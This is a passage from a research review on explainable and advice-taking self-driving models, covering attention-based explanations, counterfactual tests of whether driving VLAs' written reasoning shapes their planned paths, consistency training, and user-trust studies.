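Kim's doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, *Explainable and Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles*, explains why the group began to build controllers that also accept advice in words. Controllers like the one from 2018 are brittle in unfamiliar situations because they depend on visible objects that mattered in their training videos, and an explanation may expose this weakness but does not correct it.

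*Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* (Kim, Misu and colleagues, 2019) was the first attempt, and Rohrbach was not an author. Its controller takes a sentence of advice as an extra input, about either what to notice ("there is a pedestrian crossing") or what to do ("stop at the intersection"). Advice about what to notice reduced the median error in speed from 3.98 to 3.28 km/h. Advice about what to do reduced the median error in steering from 3.92 to 3.53 degrees but made the speed predictions slightly worse. It also contained part of the answer, because it came from annotators' descriptions of what the driver in the same clip had done.

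This work reuses the Kullback-Leibler penalty from 2018, now to compare the controller's attention maps with and without advice. The penalty trains the controller to attend to the same objects without advice as with it. For a controller trained on advice about what to notice but tested without any, the penalty reduced the speed error from 3.55 to 3.36 km/h.

Rohrbach is third of five authors on *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020) and second of eight on the journal article that followed it, *Toward explainable and advisable model for self-driving cars* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2021). Before making a driving decision, the system writes an observation, such as "the light is red", and a second text network turns it into a command, such as "the car is stopped". The controller uses the command and the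 image to predict the car's speed and its path over the next three seconds. The advice consists of general rules that link observations to actions. The system learns these rules from the reasons and descriptions in BDD-X, so no passenger has to give advice during the drive.

The 2020 model also uses a network pretrained to label every pixel of a street scene, and another that outlines individual objects, so its attention maps follow the shapes of cars and lane markings instead of spreading into blurred patches. It attends more to the road and to cars than the 2017 network did, and less to buildings and sky.

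Kim and colleagues measured how far the predicted path was from the human driver's. With the current speed as an input, the median error was 1.35 m for a model that takes only simple commands such as "turn" or "merge", 0.81 m with the learned rules, and 0.65 m with the new vision as well. Without the speed input, the errors were 2.28, 2.14 and 1.93 m, so the gains were much smaller. The generated reasons had a CIDEr-D score of 98.2, up from 69.5 for the best 2018 model. Better vision may account for much of that increase.

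Kim and colleagues then ran the system in CARLA, a driving simulator, where it failed to stop at red lights in heavy rain and at stop markings on the road. When they supplied the observation themselves ("the light is red" or "there is a stop sign"), it failed less often. This is evidence that the words affect the system's driving, though they may not be the only cause, since the controller also receives the image and could brake for something the observation does not mention. The 2018 design does not allow this test, because changing its sentence cannot change the driving.

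Twenty people also rated how much they trusted the simulated car on a scale from 1 to 5. Attention maps and written explanations raised their trust slightly, and seeing the car respond to advice raised it much more. But those who saw the car before and after the advice could also see its driving improve, such as by stopping at red lights, so the ratings don't show how much of the added trust came from the car's response to advice and how much from its better driving.

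## Testing whether the stated reason is the real one, and whether it earns trust

Neither of the 2018 papers checked its explanations by intervening on the network. Later researchers did, first in question answering and then in driving.

### A direct reply to PJ-X

Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, objected that PJ-X offers a "post hoc justification" that does not follow the system's actual processing. They wanted explanations to increase trust "for the right reasons", so they changed the text generator's inputs and training data.

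Their answering model outlines up to 80 objects in the image, gives each an attention weight, and answers from the weighted features. The explanation generator receives the same weighted features, whereas PJ-X computes a new attention map for its explanation. Sharing features this way is close to strong alignment in the driving paper.

Wu and Mooney also dropped human explanations that did not fit the answering model. For each training example, they used Grad-CAM to estimate how much each object contributed to the answer, which gives a list of numbers a. They did the same for the generator's probability of producing the human sentence, which gives a list e. The faithfulness score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

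S = (a · e) / (|a| |e|)

Suppose the answer "surfing" depends on only two objects, the surfer and the wave, with weights (0.9, 0.1). If the sentence depends on them with weights (0.8, 0.2), S is 0.99. If its weights are (0.1, 0.9), S is 0.22. Wu and Mooney discarded sentences that scored below 0.3 and added a penalty of 1 − S for the rest, which trains the generator to rely on the same objects as the answer.

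Wu and Mooney could not trace about 30% of the human explanations in VQA-X to the objects that had mattered for the answer. People may have given reasons that the model did not use, but Wu and Mooney point out that their generator may also have failed to connect the words to the right objects.

The full system scored 86.7 on CIDEr, against 71.3 for PJ-X, and its highlighted regions were slightly closer to those people had outlined (an Earth Mover's Distance of 2.52 against 2.64). Faithfulness accounts for only a small part of this lead. A version with neither the filter nor the penalty, trained on all 29,000 explanations, did better on both measures, with a CIDEr score of 88.8 and a distance of 2.41. When both versions were trained on about 15,000 explanations, the filter and penalty together raised CIDEr from 83.4 to 86.7.

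Wu and Mooney then measured faithfulness in two ways. The first was the average of S, which rose from 0.38 without the filter and penalty to 0.56 with both. Training had pushed S up directly, so some increase was to be expected. The second used LIME, which estimates each object's influence by blanking out random sets of objects and recording how the answer changes. Wu and Mooney compared the two most influential objects with the objects the explanation mentioned, and the similarity rose from 0.60 to 0.71. This is better evidence, because LIME tests the answering model by changing its input. But it covers only which objects the explanation mentions, and an explanation can mention the right object and still give the wrong reason. Wu and Mooney did not report either score for PJ-X.

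### The dispute over attention

All these systems use attention to link explanations to decisions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights show which words a network's prediction depended on, using models that classify text or answer questions about it. The weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is left out. Jain and Wallace could also often substitute a very different attention map and get the same prediction. For one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the substitute highlighted "was".

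Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but disputed what the second one showed. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention, the maps differed less. They argue that attention can provide *an* explanation even if it is not the only possible one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone should use attention to find which inputs mattered when other methods exist for that purpose.

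These experiments used text, so their numbers do not carry over to image regions. But the results add to the doubts about attention that Kim and Canny's filtering raised in their work on driving.

### Changing the stated reason

A stronger test is to change the stated reason and see whether the decision changes with it. This is impossible with Kim and colleagues' 2018 system, which writes its reason after the controller has acted, but many newer systems write the reason first. A driving VLA (vision-language-action model) writes reasoning about the road scene, then outputs a planned path for the next few seconds. The model normally computes the path partly from this text, so the text could guide the driving, and readers will naturally assume that it does.

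Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested this assumption on models they trained with about 50,000 examples from real driving logs. Besides camera images, the models received text giving the car's current state (such as its speed), its recent movements and a navigation goal. Song and colleagues trained versions that lacked some of these inputs or wrote no reasoning. In the version that writes reasoning, they also replaced the stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene before the model planned the path.

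The table shows scores out of 100 for three-second driving plans. The first column compares the plan with what the human driver did, and the second scores the driving when a simulated car carries out the plan.

| Version | Compared with human driver | In simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Writes reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Same model, stated decision replaced | 92.39 | 92.17 |
| Trained without reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
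| Trained without reasoning or images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Writes reasoning, no vehicle state or history | 57.70 | 81.32 |
| Writes reasoning, no navigation goal either | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The scores of 92.56 and 92.58 come from two separately trained models, so comparing them shows that learning to write reasoning did not improve the planning. Replacing the decision tests faithfulness directly. If the path had followed the new decision, the score should have dropped sharply, but it dropped by only 0.17 points.

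In another test, Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent movements, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned maneuver also switched sides, but in every output they inspected from one model, the written reasoning still argued for the original direction.

The models evidently continued the car's recent motion and made little use of the text or the cameras. This is partly because the test does little to reward using the cameras, as a model without images scores 92.92 on it. The results may therefore apply less to driving VLAs that depend more on their cameras.

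Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 without retraining them. They edited each model's reasoning and measured how far the planned path moved. One kind of edit turned "nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" into its mirror image. Others negated the stated decision or replaced it with one from a different scene.

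A model might react to any change of wording, so Manalu and colleagues also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. For scale, they compared the result with how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras:

effect = (shift from edit − shift from paraphrase) / shift from blank cameras

For the rewritten decision in Alpamayo-1.5, the numerator averaged 0.64 m along the path and the denominator 3.28 m, which gives about 19%. That was the largest effect of any edit to content. The table lists the effects for all four models, with AutoVLA tested on two datasets.

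| Model and dataset | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | All text deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 8% | 1% | 1% | 19% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 10% | 1% | 4% | 26% |
| ORION, DriveLM | −1% | 4% | 1% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 15% | 3% | 2% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 19% | 18% | 14% | 0% |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than any change to its content did. AutoVLA depends on having its reasoning text in some form, but most of what a user reads there could be different without much effect on the path.

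Rewriting the decision had a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras, which is not negligible because blanking them is a drastic change. It shifted the end of Alpamayo-1.5's planned path by about two meters. A small effect also does not prove that the original text played no part, because an edited reason contradicts what the cameras show, and a model that uses both may follow the cameras when they conflict.

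### Agreement and dependence

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited reasoning matched the path. For scenes where the reasoning described a move left or right, they recorded which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched the described direction in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance.

Whether a model's text matches its driving is a separate question from whether the text affects the driving. AutoVLA's text best described its driving, but most changes to that text hardly affected the path. The text and path may agree because both come from the same images, vehicle history and driving instruction. Alpamayo-1.5 reacted most to changes in its text, but it often went the opposite way from what the text said, so a reader cannot use the text to predict the direction.

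The measure may partly explain Alpamayo-1.5's poor match. Its reasoning often concerns small sideways adjustments, and a car that shifts slightly left on a road that bends right still ends up on the right. Even so, the typical endpoints of its "left" and "right" paths were only 0.01 m apart, compared with 7.06 m for AutoVLA.

In the same study, Manalu and colleagues also digitally removed an object that a model had named as relevant, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new reasoning consistently stopped mentioning the object, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. But the path did not always change with the reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning switched from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed almost the same.

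Two other 2026 studies also distinguish fluent reasoning from the process behind a decision. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which things in a scene affect the car and what would happen if they changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and a model's accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to the accuracy of its driving paths. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested eight models by removing objects from photographs. Explanations written after answering tracked the objects' influence on the answer better than reasoning written beforehand, with average correlations of 0.30 against 0.20 on one dataset and 0.26 against 0.13 on the other. Writing the reason first, as driving VLAs do, evidently does not make it more faithful.

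### Training models to be consistent

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tried to fix the problem in training. Their driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a maneuver, and then outputs a path. A second network, which they call Pinocchio, checks five links:

- whether the description fits the scene
- whether the justification follows from the description
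- whether the maneuver follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the maneuver
- whether the path also fits the justification

The driving model earns a reward for passing these checks and another for planning a path close to the human driver's.

On about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany, all five links held in 61.4% of Pinocchio's outputs, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths and 57.5% for one rewarded for reasoning like an expert's. Pinocchio's average path error was 4.32 m, only slightly higher than the 4.17 m of the model trained on accuracy alone. Gemini, a Google model, both labeled the examples from which Pinocchio learned and judged the final results, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's standards. However, its labels agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link.

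Foutter and colleagues also used Gemini to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. Their model's reasoning and path were both appropriate in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. These are about five and three scenes, too few to establish a difference. All the models failed on more than 90% of the hazards.

Pinocchio's main limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model can write a consistent account and still compute its path without using the text. AutoVLA shows how this could happen, since its stated direction nearly always fits its path, but most edits to the text barely change that path. Pinocchio would score this agreement highly without detecting that the path depends only weakly on the text.

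### What explanations do to trust

Both 2018 papers present explanations as a way to earn users' trust, but neither measured trust. Park and colleagues came closest by testing whether people could guess when the system was right. Later studies did ask people, but often about something simpler than trust. In *UniDrive* (2026), for example, 25 drivers preferred the new system's explanations to those of other models, which the paper treats as a step toward trust. Akula and Zhu (2022) studied trust and reliance directly in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*. They restricted their experiments to tasks where attention agrees well with measured importance, and still concluded that attention maps do not work as explanations for users.

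The largest of these driving studies, *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024), tested wrong explanations. It showed 232 people short videos of a simulated self-driving car that explained its actions in speech and on a dashboard display. Each person saw nine situations in three versions that differed only in the explanation, and the car always drove correctly. In one situation, the accurate version said that the car was braking for a pedestrian. The second version wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason, and the third also got the action wrong, saying that the car was merging right.

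With accurate explanations, participants preferred to rely on the car rather than take control themselves in 36.5% of cases. This fell to 24.3% when the explanation gave the wrong reason and to 16.0% when it also misdescribed the car's action. Average confidence in the car's driving ability fell from 5.16 out of 10 to 3.68 and then 2.84, although the driving had not changed. The study had no version without an explanation, so it does not show whether accurate explanations raised trust. The participants were also young, averaging about 24, and many were students.

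Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that errors in the explanation lowered confidence in the driving. Whether participants were right to lose confidence depends on how the car produces its explanations, which passengers cannot tell. If the same process produces the explanation and the driving, a car that mentions a cyclist where there is a pedestrian may have misjudged the road. If a separate generator writes the explanation afterward, as in the 2018 driving system, the generator may have made the mistake even though the car judged the road correctly.

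Participants could see these errors on the screen. They could not see what is wrong with the unfaithful explanation "because the light is red", since the light really is red, even though the car is braking for the van ahead. This study would have counted that explanation as accurate, and passengers would probably trust it as much as the other accurate ones. The study therefore shows that people penalize explanations that misdescribe the scene. It did not test explanations that describe the scene correctly but give the wrong reason for the car's action.

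*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) describes another test of incorrect explanations. The test could not establish that they make more than 60% of people feel less comfortable. All participants wanted to hear the explanation before the maneuver, when a passenger still has time to react and a wrong reason could do the most harm.

Explanations can also increase trust without making it better placed. Suppose passengers rely on a car in half of all situations, whether or not it is about to make a mistake. If explanations raise this to 70% in both cases, passengers are more exposed to the car's mistakes. If reliance instead rises to 70% when the car is right and falls to 30% when it is wrong, passengers are safer, though average reliance is unchanged if the two cases are equally common. To distinguish these outcomes, a study has to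 include both good and bad driving. Kaufman and colleagues excluded three situations from their analysis because the car drove imperfectly in them, which suited their question but rules out this comparison.

Telling passengers how confident the system is may help them judge when to trust it. *When2Talk* (2026), in its review of research on explanations in automated vehicles, cites evidence that communicating uncertainty helps people judge what the system can do. A passenger told that the system has low confidence in its reading of a traffic light has a reason to watch the junction that an unqualified "because the light is red" would not give.
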